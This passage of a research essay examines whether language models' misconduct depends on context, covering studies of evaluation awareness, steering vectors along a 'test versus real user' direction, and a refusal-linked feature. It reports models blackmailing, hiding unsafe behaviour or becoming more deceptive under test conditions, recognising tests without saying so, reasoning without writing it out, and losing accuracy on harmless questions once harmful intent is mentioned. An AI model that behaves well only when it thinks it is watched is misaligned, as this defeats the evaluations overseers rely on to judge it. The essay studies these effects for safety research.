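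The same pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training still often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

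However, the effects of training are not always narrow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Public benchmarks already measure these problems, so the result may not apply to failures nobody has described yet.

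None of this evidence meets the three-part standard. Experiments that change an AI's name or add tools compare separate contexts rather than small steps along a series. The evidence is about conduct and does not show a matching jump in hidden states. Training is an intervention, but it changes too much of a network to isolate the effect of a boundary. A simpler explanation is that the model learned good conduct case by case and becomes less reliable as situations grow less familiar. A graded series of situations could distinguish between these explanations. It might start with a plain conversation, then add an unused tool, a useful tool, a long-term goal and finally a conflict between the goal and the rules. If a boundary is responsible, misconduct should rise suddenly at one step, rather than gradually as it would if unfamiliarity were the cause.

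### Recognising a test

The boundary between a test and ordinary use would matter more than most, because developers judge models by their conduct in tests. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the tests measure recognition as much as conduct. Let m be the rate of misconduct when the model does not recognise a test, and q the share of tests that it recognises. If it never misbehaves in the tests it recognises, then

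measured misconduct = (1 − q)m

If m is 8 per cent, the measured misbehaviour rate is 4 per cent for a model that recognises half the tests and zero for one that recognises them all.

Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's misconduct on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the hidden states, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The true rate outside tests could be higher, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests.

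This experiment changed behaviour by intervening on hidden states, so it is stronger evidence than a comparison of prompts. However, it only compares behaviour with and without the vector, and does not show where behaviour switches across a series of contexts. The vector may also represent more than recognition of tests. If it includes a general suspicion that something is wrong with a request, removing it could make the model less careful in real use too.

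Test-like prompts can shift models' behaviour in different directions. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Nguyen and colleagues in which models tended to hide unsafe behaviour under test conditions. It also describes work by Pan and colleagues in which models, especially larger ones, were more deceptive with benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversations. Test prompts often contain temptations that ordinary conversations lack, so some of the difference may come from the prompts' content rather than from models recognising that they are being tested.

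Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made the most detailed measurements, using six open models, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They reused 16 pairs of short prompts from Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They took the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of prompt as a direction, and scored other prompts by their position along it.

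The scores separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of every model, the AUROC was above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. A random direction did not separate them this way. At some layers of the Olmo models, though, the AUROC was below 0.5, so the scores tended to rank the two kinds of prompt the wrong way round. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in topic, length and style, so the direction may be a shortcut that partly follows those differences.

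Few replies showed any sign of awareness of being tested. A judging model rated 3,000 replies from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test), and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies received 0. The hidden-state scores hardly predicted which replies would show awareness, with correlations below 0.19. A strong correlation would have been hard to find because so few replies scored above 0 and every prompt in this comparison came from the honesty benchmark.

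Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models along the direction, at strengths from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Steering towards the test end generally made replies show more awareness. The average rating rose by at most about 0.7 for the smaller Olmo model and 0.2 for the larger one. Steering the other way had little effect because the ratings were already close to zero. One Qwen model returned empty replies at some strengths and layers, so strong steering can damage a model as well as move it towards another category.

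These steps change the strength of the intervention while the context stays the same. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can influence what a model writes about being tested, but it does not show that ordinary prompts cross a boundary along that direction. It also did not measure whether the models behaved better.

A model's words alone are becoming a less reliable sign of whether it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe hidden states in words and another to reconstruct them from the descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning it. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods, because a plausible description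 can still be wrong. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

In a simpler context effect, an intervention helped identify the mechanism. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. They traced much of the fall to a feature connected with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Steering against that one feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

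These preliminary results link a change in context, an internal feature and a change in behaviour. They do not establish a boundary, because the context was tested only with and without the harmful statement. The feature could rise evenly as the stated intention becomes more harmful, with the answer changing only when the correct option no longer scores highest. Testing statements that range in small steps from idle curiosity to a clear plan to hurt someone would show whether the feature jumps and the answer changes at the same step. Repeating the series with weaker and stronger steering would show whether the jump and the change in answer move together.
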